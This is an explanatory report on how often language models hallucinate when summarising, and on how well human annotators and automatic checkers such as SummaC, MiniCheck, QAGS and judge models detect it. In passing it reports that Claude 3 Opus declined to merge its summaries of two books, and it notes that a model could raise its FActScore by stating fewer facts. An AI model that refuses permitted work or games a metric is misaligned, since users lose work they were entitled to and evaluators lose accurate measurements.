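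The 6% figure for GPT-5 is the most favourable count, because it excludes a further 16% of sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge. That share tied with DeepSeek-V3's as the highest in the corpus. The prompt demanded that the model keep strictly to the passage, and by that standard 22% of GPT-5's sentences lacked clear support. If such sentences occur independently, about 70% of GPT-5's five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

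Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in both datasets, with results that are hard to reconcile. In VeriGray, 3% of its sentences are unfaithful. At about five sentences per summary, only about 15% of its summaries would be unfaithful even if each of those sentences fell in a different one. In FaithBench, 49% of its summaries contain an unwanted hallucination. Dropping awkward passages must explain part of the difference, but it would have had to remove nearly all of Claude's bad summaries to explain all of it. The two teams probably also labelled many of the same sentences differently.

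The *FaithBench* annotators and Ding and colleagues labelled some sentences differently. In one article, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to Syrian airspace. All the *FaithBench* annotators called the change unwanted, but Ding and colleagues labelled the sentence ambiguous because of the word "its". Most readers would surely take Turkey to mean Turkish airspace, so the earlier *FaithBench* label seems better here. Another article reports that a chemical plant had "another explosion" in July 2013, which the summary describes as the plant's last. Two of three *FaithBench* annotators found this questionable. Ding and colleagues decided it needed outside knowledge, since the article does not rule out a later explosion.

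### Everyday conversations

Hallucination rates can be high even when the texts are not chosen for difficulty. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of 192 ordinary conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, was instructed to be faithful and concise, and summarised each conversation in two to nine sentences. Two professional annotators checked every summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements between the annotators. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries.

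The annotators' long list of hallucinations included putting two turns in the wrong order, attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, turning a question into a statement and explaining a term that the speakers had not explained. A more tolerant standard would count the last of these as helpful elaboration. A typical error affected only one sentence of a summary. The 70% figure therefore means that summaries usually contain a flaw somewhere, but many of those flaws would matter little to someone catching up on a conversation about recipes.

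Ramnath and colleagues kept one further type of error, *viewpoint distortion*, separate from the others. In one conversation, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe online. A summary might report that the assistant looked one up, although a reader of the conversation can't know whether it did. This error occurred in 20.8% of the summaries. The researchers consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, for example, a record of what a bank's adviser told a client.

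They also found that nearly 30% of the summaries left out at least one turn entirely, most often from the middle of the conversation. Unsupported additions occurred mostly near the end of the summary, in line with the earlier finding about long outputs.

### Whole books

Checking a summary of a novel requires someone who knows the novel. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The researchers bought the 26 books these annotators named, nearly all published in 2023 or early 2024. Books this recent were unlikely to be in the models' training data, so the models could not easily summarise them from memory. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, the word pieces in which models process text.

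In February 2024, five models each summarised every book. Most could not process a whole novel at once, so each model summarised one stretch of text at a time and then merged the summaries in pairs until one remained. GPT-4 split the final summaries into single claims that made sense on their own, such as "Iris Winnow befriends fellow correspondent Attie in Avalon Bluff." The readers labelled 3,158 claims, gave reasons for their labels and, where they could, quoted passages from the book as evidence.

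| Model | Tokens read at a time | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus's lead may not be due to its ability to read most of the books in one go, since GPT-4 Turbo also read long stretches and did no better than GPT-4, which read a few pages at a time. Claude's figures cover only 24 books, because it declined to merge its summaries of the other two.

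Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. Most concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. One false claim was that Roman Kitt's father was pressing him to join the family business, when in the novel the father pays bribes to get Roman his dream job. To refute half of the claims, the reader had to combine evidence from across the book. A claim that one character confronts another, for instance, can be wrong because the book contains no such scene. A checker who looks only at the passage most similar to the claim would have trouble with errors like these.

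Annotators marked every claim as faithful in only four of the 130 summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two of those four, although only 71.5% of its claims were faithful. If errors were independent, a model with that rate and about 23 claims per summary would produce a fully faithful summary less than once in a thousand attempts. Some books may be easier to summarise, or some annotators may be more lenient. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because almost every book had only one annotator. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the same annotator judged all five summaries of a book.

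The readers also commented on each set of claims as a whole, and many of their complaints were about problems unrelated to faithfulness that a check of individual claims would have missed. They criticised 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's for leaving out something important. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries also gave too much space to the end of the book.

Two successors from 2026 do not provide comparable error rates. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. Having the text generally improved the summaries, but the scores come mainly from the same two models, with a human evaluation as a cross-check. *LongNovel* (2026) covers 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English books, in stretches of up to 100,000 tokens. It is designed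 to test checkers, so exactly half of its 600 test summaries contain hallucinations. The researchers had language models insert many of these deliberately, so the proportion does not measure how often a model errs unprompted.

### Where annotators disagree

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when most claims are faithful, because two people who approved nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa:

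κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kim and colleagues found second readers for two of their books. These readers agreed with the first readers on 105 of 115 claims, or 91.3%. The kappa was only 0.621, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 77% of the claims.

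Two readers who differ on nearly 9% of claims cannot measure an error rate of 2% precisely. Suppose that r is the true share of unfaithful claims, that annotators miss a share m of these, and that they wrongly flag a share f of the faithful ones. The rate they report is then

(1 − m)r + f(1 − r)

Suppose annotators miss 20% of unfaithful sentences (m) and wrongly flag 2% of faithful ones (f). A weak model with a true error rate of 30% would then have a reported rate of 25.4%, and a strong model with a true rate of 3% would have a reported rate of 4.3%. Nearly half of the errors reported for the strong model would be annotator mistakes. Labelling noise therefore makes models look more alike than they are, and as models improve, mistaken flags make up a larger share of the reported errors.

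Inference and world knowledge cause much of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, but fell to 0.58 when annotators also had to separate the questionable ones. Both values reflect a second round in which annotators discussed their differences, so they overstate how often two people would independently reach the same verdict. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, agreement was in some cases no better than chance, even though most of them were experts.

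In the BBC study, agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 when they marked unsupported words, and was around 0.9 when they judged whether a summary was true, which they could look up on the web. This gap is consistent with support being harder to judge than truth, though marking single words is also a different task from judging whole summaries. *FEQA* reports that people agreed less on freely worded summaries, the kind current models usually write, than on ones that mostly copied the article.

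A study's design can also produce high agreement. The two annotators who reviewed part of *LongNovel* reached an agreement of 0.902 on whether a summary contained a hallucination. They saw each faulty summary next to a sound version of the same text and could look for the difference, which users who receive a single summary cannot do.

Checking summaries sentence by sentence does not fully correct the leniency of overall verdicts. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences and used language models to judge each claim within those sentences. The human labels matched the average of those judgements more closely than the worst one. A manual check confirmed that some sentences people had passed contained unsupported claims. Sentence-level error rates may therefore be too low for long, dense sentences, which is a good reason to split them into claims,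 as Kim and colleagues did.

### The cost and age of the figures

The annotation for *FABLES* cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Checking the five summaries of one book took about eleven hours, not counting the time spent reading the book. At that price, researchers cannot repeat the work each time a company releases a model, so the results of even a careful study soon cover only models that many people no longer use. The newest model with a sentence-level rate in these studies is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

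In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), three crowd workers per sample scored summaries by more recent models, namely GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, from 1 to 5. Summaries by human writers averaged 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness. These scores can rank the writers, but they don't show what share of sentences is unsupported.

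## How automatic checkers decide whether a text is supported

Because human annotation is so expensive, researchers and companies also use automatic checkers. These programs compare an output with its source and compute a score or a verdict. There are several families, and they miss different errors. An invented example shows how each one works. The source is a short council notice:

> The council closed the Mill Lane bridge to vehicles on 3 March. Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports, and repairs may take six months. Buses will use the ring road, but pedestrians can still cross the bridge.

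A model rewrites it as follows:

> On 3 March the council closed the Mill Lane bridge to vehicles. Engineers had found cracks, caused by flooding, in two of its supports. Repairs will take six months, and buses will use the ring road.

The output makes five claims, and the notice supports three of them.

| Claim in the output | Relation to the notice |
|---|---|
| The council closed the bridge to vehicles on 3 March. | Supported |
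| Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. | Supported |
| Flooding caused the cracks. | Added cause |
| Repairs will take six months. | Lost hedge: the notice says "may" |
| Buses will use the ring road. | Supported |

The output also leaves out that pedestrians can still cross. The checker scores in this example only illustrate how each computation works, but the counts of shared words are exact.

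### Word overlap

For years the standard automatic score for summaries was ROUGE. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a set of measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs an output shares with summaries written by people. The most common variant, as Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe it, compares *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

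F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the human summary, and recall R is the share of the human summary's n-grams that also occur in the output. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. For example, if the human summary contains the sentence "Repairs may take six months", the single words include "may" and the pairs include "may take".

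| Sentence in the output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs will take six months. | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Repairs may take nine months. | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The work could last half a year. | 0 | 0 |

The two wrong sentences score well, and the only correct one scores zero because it uses different words. A dropped or added "not" is just as hard to detect. In an example from Wang and colleagues, adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning, but the two versions still have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.93.

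The problem gets worse in longer texts because every word counts equally. In a direct comparison with the notice, 32 of the bridge output's 36 words have a counterpart. The other four are "caused", "by", "flooding" and one of the two uses of "will". Changing that "will" back to "may" would raise the count only to 33. In a 200-word summary, the same correction would change the score by half a percentage point.

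### Entailment checkers

An entailment model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and outputs three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. To check a summary, one can use the whole source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) explains that this worked badly because the available models had been trained on pairs of single sentences and failed on long documents. In one example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

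SummaC therefore compares single sentences:

1. Split the source into M sentences and the output into N sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair and record E_ij, the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j.
3. For each output sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the output sentences.

In one formula, the score is

(1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

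For the bridge output, the probabilities might look like this:

| | Output sentence 1 | Output sentence 2 | Output sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice sentence 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Notice sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Notice sentence 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.45. In Laban and colleagues' example, the highest values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, down from a score of 0.91. The separate values are more informative than the average because they show which sentence is unsupported. In a ten-sentence summary, nine sentences at 0.98 and an invented one at 0.04 would still average 0.89.

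The third sentence of the bridge output would probably score badly even if it had kept "may". It takes the repairs from one sentence of the notice and the buses from another, so neither sentence entails all of it. Larger units, such as pairs of sentences or paragraphs, avoid this problem but bring back some of the difficulty with long premises.

A weakness of taking the maximum is that one mistakenly high probability is enough to make the checker accept an unsupported sentence, and a long source offers more chances for such a mistake. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all the probabilities in a column, counting how many fall into each of 50 equal intervals and applying learned weights to the counts. With only five intervals, the counts for the third column above would be 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 artificial examples.

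Later checkers use models trained for this comparison. AlignScore was trained on several tasks that involve comparing the meaning of two texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). It compares statements with larger chunks of the source, so one chunk could contain the facts about both repairs and buses.

*MiniCheck* (2024) focuses on sentences that make several claims and on claims whose evidence is spread over several sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4 generates its training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when taken together. For the closing date of the bridge, these could be "The bridge closed the day after the inspection" and "The inspection took place on 2 March". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes both sentences and supports the claim. A second document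 leaves out one of the sentences and usually doesn't support the claim. The two documents can be nearly identical, so the checker has to learn which detail matters.

Another set of examples starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary are no longer supported. The best version of MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 artificial examples of both kinds and 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

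MiniCheck scores each output sentence against the document and counts a score above 0.5 as support. It does not distinguish contradictions from additions. The three bridge sentences might score 0.97, 0.08 and 0.40, so only the first would pass. If the third scored 0.55, it would pass too, and the result would not reveal the lost hedge. Because MiniCheck checks each sentence in isolation, it can misjudge sentences that contain pronouns. "Its supports", for example, makes sense only after a sentence that mentions the bridge. A preliminary step can replace the pronoun with the name.

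Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) usually gives the whole output one score. The score ranges from 0 (no evidence in the source) to 1 (full support), according to Vectara's *hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive*. Vectara's leaderboard counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. Much of HHEM's training data is confidential, but Tamber and colleagues report that it includes part of RAGTruth, one of the human-labelled datasets mentioned earlier.

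A single score for a whole summary can miss an error in one part of it. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that HHEM's scores tended to stay high because most sentences were correct. They split each summary into segments and flagged the whole summary if any segment scored low. The bridge output might pass with an overall score of 0.62 but fail when its segments are scored separately, because the one about flooding scores 0.10.

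### Question-answering checkers

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a checker called QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. Select names and noun phrases from the output as possible answers.
2. Use a question-generating model to write questions with those answers, and keep the 20 most probable questions after removing duplicates and poor ones.
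3. Use a question-answering model to answer every question twice, once from the output and once from the source. It can also return "unanswerable".
4. Compare each pair of answers by word overlap, using the F1 formula above, and average the results.

Their example is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credits Kevin Sinfield, so the question of who scored his first try of the season receives two different answers. The bridge output might lead to these questions:

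| Question | Answer from the output | Answer from the notice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the council close the bridge to vehicles? | 3 March | 3 March | 1 |
| What had engineers found? | cracks | cracks | 1 |
| What caused the cracks? | flooding | unanswerable | 0 |
| How long will repairs take? | six months | six months | 1 |
| Which road will buses use? | the ring road | the ring road | 1 |

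The score is 0.80. QAGS detects the added cause and identifies the word responsible, but it does not penalise the lost hedge. All the answers are names or noun phrases, so no question tests the difference between "may" and "will". A better question-answering model would not fix this, because the program discards the information when it selects the answers.

Comparing answers by their words also has a weakness that ROUGE has, which is that answers with the same meaning can score poorly because they are worded differently. "Half a year" and "six months" share no words and would score zero. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", two names for the same organisation.

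QuestEval's precision score is almost the same as QAGS. The method adds a recall score based on questions about the *source*. Let D be the source, S the output and q a question. W(q, D) is the question's estimated importance, and U(q, S) is the probability that the output does not answer it. Then

recall = Σ_q W(q, D) × (1 − U(q, S)) / Σ_q W(q, D)

Suppose QuestEval generates five questions from the notice, about the closing date (weight 0.9), the cracks (0.7), the length of the repairs (0.8), the bus route (0.6) and who can still cross (0.5). The output answers all but the last, so recall is 3.0/3.5, or 0.86. QuestEval then combines precision and recall with the F1 formula, which gives 0.83 for the bridge output.

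Recall depends only on whether the output contains an answer. A summary that wrongly said repairs would take nine months would still get credit for answering the question about their length. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a correct answer in different words would count, and they left the detection of wrong answers to precision. The combined score can be hard to interpret because a summary that invents a little and one that omits a little can both score 0.83, so it is better to report precision and recall separately. Researchers still use QAGS and QuestEval. *QFS-Composer* (2026), for example, describes both as part of its evaluation of summaries in less-resourced languages.

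### Claim decomposition

A sentence can be partly right, as the second and third sentences of the bridge output are. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that an average sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method breaks an output y into a list A_y of *atomic facts*, short statements that each convey one piece of information. It then calculates the share that a body of knowledge C supports:

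f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|

Min and colleagues applied this to biographies and used Wikipedia as C. A faithfulness check uses the source as C. Usually one model splits the text into claims, and another model, or the same one with a new prompt, verifies each claim. If both steps work correctly, the bridge output scores 3/5, or 60%, and the list shows which two claims failed.

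The formula gives all facts equal weight, so the score depends on how finely the text is split. A program that splits more finely could divide the first claim into four: the council closed a bridge, the bridge is at Mill Lane, the closure applies to vehicles, and it began on 3 March. The same output would then have six supported claims out of eight and score 75%. When *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models extract claims from articles, GPT-4o produced 22.4 per article on average and Gemma-27b produced 14.0. Two scores are comparable only if the same program split both outputs.

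Splitting can also introduce errors. If a faithful output says that repairs may take six months and the program shortens this to "Repairs take six months", the checker will wrongly mark the output as unsupported because the splitting step removed the hedge. Splitting takes a lot of computation as well. *MiniCheck* estimates that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, which means 130 to 205 checks if each fact is compared with five documents. This is one reason its developers trained a model to check all the facts in a sentence together.

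Decomposition is clearly useful for elaborations because it lets a checker apply different standards to different claims. *ReLay* (2026) evaluates plain-language summaries of medical research and sorts their claims into two groups. It checks claims that restate the original abstract against that abstract, and claims that add background against articles in the medical database PubMed. Each claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support, and *ReLay* averages the scores separately for each group.

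For the bridge output, this method might give half a point to the claim that lost its hedge. The restated claims would then average (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or about 0.88. The claim about flooding would go into the background group, where whether it passes depends on how strict the checker is about evidence. An engineering article may be evidence that floods can crack bridge supports, but not that a flood cracked these ones. The checker therefore also has to apply the earlier distinction between general knowledge and facts about the case.

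### Judge models

A judge model is a general language model that receives the source, the output and instructions for checking the output against the source. It needs no special training, so the prompt defines faithfulness. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues prompt the judge with one summary sentence at a time and the whole document. They instruct it to accept a sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Changes of style are acceptable, and a phrase with no factual content, such as "In summary", counts as faithful. When in doubt, the judge must answer "not faithful". It replies with a single 0 or 1.

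With this prompt, a judge should accept the first bridge sentence and reject the other two. The instruction about doubtful cases matters most for the sentence that changes "may take" to "will take", because a judge told to give the output the benefit of the doubt might accept that change.

Small changes to a prompt can also change what counts as supported. *HalluScan* (2026) instructs its judge to split a response into claims and assess each one against the supplied context *and general knowledge*. The earlier sentence about Merck could pass under that instruction. A hallucination rate from a judge model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

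Judges can assess single sentences, lists of claims or whole summaries, and some prompts ask for reasoning before the verdict. Some evaluators combine several judges. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard, for example, uses models from three companies to reduce the effect of any judge favouring its own outputs. All these methods are expensive because every check requires a call to a large model. By comparison, HHEM can process about 2,000 tokens in 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Zhang, Wang and Meng.

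To help the judge assess a new summary, Tamber and colleagues' *FaithJudge* adds examples to the prompt. These are other models' summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked the errors. Each mark includes the faulty words, the relevant part of the article and a *FaithBench* label such as "unwanted". To test the method, the researchers used nine of the ten annotated summaries of each *FaithBench* article as examples and asked the judge to assess the tenth. The standard judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

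Suppose annotators had already marked "The bridge will reopen in six months" as an error in another summary of the notice and pointed to the word "may" in the notice. Their annotation would give the judge an example of a lost hedge being treated as an error and show where the evidence is. An invented flood would be harder to catch if no earlier summary had made a similar mistake. Mistaken annotations could also mislead the judge, and Tamber and colleagues found some in *FaithBench*.

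The main limitation is that people must first annotate several summaries of the same source. This is feasible for a leaderboard that tests every new model on a fixed set of articles. The method doesn't help someone who wants to check a summary of their own contract, because nobody has annotated other summaries of it.

### Checking a paraphrase in both directions

The methods described so far mostly test whether the source supports the output. A strict paraphrase must also entail the source. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) defines paraphrase as entailment in both directions. A checker can test this by running an entailment model twice, swapping premise and hypothesis the second time. The following illustrative scores are for rewrites of "Repairs may take six months".

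| Rewrite | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source |
|---|---|---|
| The repair work could last half a year. | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Repairs will take six months. | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Repairs may take several months. | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The direction in which entailment fails shows what went wrong. "Will take" entails "may take" but does not follow from it, so the second rewrite claims too much. The third follows from the source but omits the exact period. Taking the lower of the two scores catches both problems with a single test but does not show which one occurred.

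Many paraphrase systems measure similarity instead. They use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, and compare two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

BERTScore gives every word an embedding that depends on its context. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages their cosine similarities. It improves on ROUGE because "half a year" can get credit for resembling "six months". But "may" and "will" also occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot show whether a rewrite strengthened or weakened a claim.

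Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) collected 108,463 sentence pairs for *PAWS*. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, but many pairs differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and a language model selected versions that sounded natural. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get enough true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the main dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

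A similar swap in the bridge notice gives "Pedestrians will use the ring road, but buses can still cross the bridge." This has the same words as the original sentence but would send buses onto a cracked bridge. A method that only counts words gives the pair a perfect score. A model that uses word order can learn the difference if it is trained on suitable examples. BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified only 33% of the *PAWS* pairs made from questions on the website Quora after training on ordinary Quora pairs. Adding about 12,000 *PAWS* pairs to its training data raised this to 85%.

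Low similarity is equally weak evidence that two sentences differ in meaning. Nighojkar and Licato paid people to write sentences that meant the same as a given one but looked as different as possible. The payment in dollars was

m / (1 + e^(5b))²

One paraphrasing task paid for a paraphrase only if an entailment model found entailment in both directions between it and the original, and paid more when a program called BLEURT gave the pair a lower similarity score. A valid paraphrase earned 25 cents at a similarity of 0 and about 99 cents at −1. BLEURT scores usually run from −2.2 to 1.1, and 2,659 of the 5,007 attempts passed the entailment test with a score of at most 0.5. The entailment model could be wrong about some of these, but the task shows why a paraphrase checker should test meaning and similarity separately.

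### Which methods detect omissions

Two-way entailment detects omissions in a paraphrase but is too strict for a summary. Measuring omissions in a summary requires starting from the source and deciding which parts the summary should contain. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* does this by reversing claim decomposition: a model extracts claims from the article and checks whether the summary supports each one. For the bridge notice, the output supports four of five claims. One of the four is that repairs *may* take six months, which passes because the output uses "will", and "will" entails "may". The reversed check detects that the output omits pedestrians, but it does not detect the output's two unsupported claims.

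The next table shows how the illustrative scores would change if the output also said "Pedestrians can still cross the bridge", or if it repeated its first sentence.

| Method | Original output | Missing fact added | First sentence repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Supported share of the output's claims | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| QAGS | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
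| Share of the notice's claims found in the output | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

SummaC and the supported share rise by the same amount in both cases, because any added correct sentence makes the errors a smaller proportion of the text. QAGS discards repeated questions, but any additional correct fact, however trivial, would still raise its score. AlignScore, MiniCheck and HHEM also test only whether the source supports the output. Min and colleagues warn that a model can improve its *FActScore* by writing fewer facts. Only the methods in the last two rows measure omission. ROUGE's recall is a rough substitute if someone has written a good summary for comparison, though it measures missing words rather than missing information.

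Judge models measure omission only if the prompt asks about it. In *German4All*, Anschütz, Pham and colleagues (2025) studied a German dataset of paraphrases at five reading levels. They asked human raters and a judge model how often a paraphrase left information out and, separately, how often it added some, with answers from "never" to "often". They also asked both whether the additions were embellishments, explanations, correct facts or incorrect ones. Separate answers are especially useful for simplified texts, because omissions may be intentional but invented details are not.

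QuestEval learns which omissions matter from the questions answered in human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, so its weights reflect what news editors considered important. Scialom and colleagues point out that the buyer and the seller in a contract may need different information from the same document. A news editor might reasonably cut the clause about pedestrians from the bridge notice, but that clause matters most to someone who walks to work over the bridge. A judge's prompt can describe that reader, whereas QuestEval would need new training data to adjust its weights.

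## How far the automatic checkers can be trusted

Researchers test a checker by running it on texts that people have labelled and comparing its verdicts with the labels. *Recall* is the share of unfaithful sentences that the checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful sentences that it passes. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity, so a checker that guesses at random, or gives every sentence the same verdict, scores about 50%.

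### Agreement with human labels

On *FaithBench*, the collection of disputed summaries, no checker did much better than guessing. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if its label was unwanted or questionable. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%. GPT-4o reached 56.3%, the best version of HHEM 55.7% and the best version of MiniCheck 55.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%, worse than guessing. True-NLI, an entailment checker from Google, scored 50.6%, with a *macro F1* (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) of 28%. A program that passed every summary would get a balanced accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of about 25%, so True-NLI must have passed nearly all of them.

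The scores are low partly because the researchers chose summaries on which the checkers disagreed. When five checkers disagree about a summary, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries cannot exceed 80%. The scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries.

The best judge models look better on VeriGray, the corpus of sentence labels by Ding and colleagues. The specificities in the table were calculated from the published figures by doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting the recall. Lynx is a language model trained specifically to detect hallucinations.

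| Checker | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 72.0% | 95.2% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 93.9% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Lynx 70B | 38.7% | 93.5% | 54.2% | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 95.9% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 99.5% | 90.1% | 60.4% |

These checkers differ mainly in how many unfaithful sentences they find. GPT-5 misses three in ten, MiniCheck 7B misses three in four, and DeepSeek-V3 misses nearly four in five, although it is almost always right when it flags a sentence.

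Even GPT-5's figures somewhat overstate its performance. They exclude the roughly 10% of sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge, and the judge models usually mislabelled those needing outside knowledge as faithful. The annotators also used disagreements with five models, including GPT-5, to decide which labels to recheck, so the final labels may be biased towards GPT-5's judgements. The web pages in the top row were the ones the annotators had saved, which made the right evidence easier to find than it would be in practice.

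A checker like this can still save work by identifying sentences that are likely to be faithful. GPT-5 with web pages rated more than 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A person could then spend most of their time checking the rest.

### Mistakes in the human labels

When a checker and a human label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge their 1,749 claims, then used further judge prompts to discard poorly reasoned objections. This left 344 claims for people to reread, at about four minutes each. The original label was wrong for 117 of them, 159 were the debatable cases discussed earlier, and the models were clearly wrong on the remaining 68.

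Most of the corrections turned "unsupported" into "supported". Unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897 even though the researchers had removed the debatable cases. Checkers had therefore been marked wrong for passing claims that were supported. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite mistake, people passing unsupported sentences, so there is no simple rule for adjusting old scores.

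The corrections also changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck 7B fell from second place to fifth, although its macro F1 rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose more, from 72.7% to 85.4%. But the labels that people rechecked were selected using four general language models, so a labelling mistake that only MiniCheck detected would have stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them are also made by OpenAI, so o1's verdicts may resemble theirs. They also warn that the combined 16% figure for wrong and debatable labels applies to their filtered sample, not to the 14 original benchmarks.

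On the corrected data, small checkers fall further behind when verifying a claim takes several steps of reasoning. On the claims from 11 of the benchmarks, which cover summaries and answers to questions, MiniCheck 7B scored 82.0% and o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 85.4%. On CoverBench, which requires multi-step reasoning, often over tables, they scored 59.3% and 75.1%.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

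Two checkers with similar balanced accuracy can err in opposite directions, one making a summariser look better than it is and the other making it look worse. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers on the interview summaries from *TofuEval*, and all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4-Turbo underestimated the remaining error rate by 12.3 percentage points, while a small version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries instead of sentences, the underestimate grew to 18.3 points and the overestimate to 21.2.

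The checkers often flagged different sentences as well. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the sentences that GPT-4-Turbo or MiniCheck 7B flagged were flagged by both. A developer who read the flagged sentences to find out what a model gets wrong could draw different conclusions depending on the checker.

Some of the checkers' mistakes depend on how a claim is worded. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also appeared in the source. In summaries, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when the wording was new. The checkers can therefore rate a model that paraphrases well as less faithful than one that copies.

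### What moves a score

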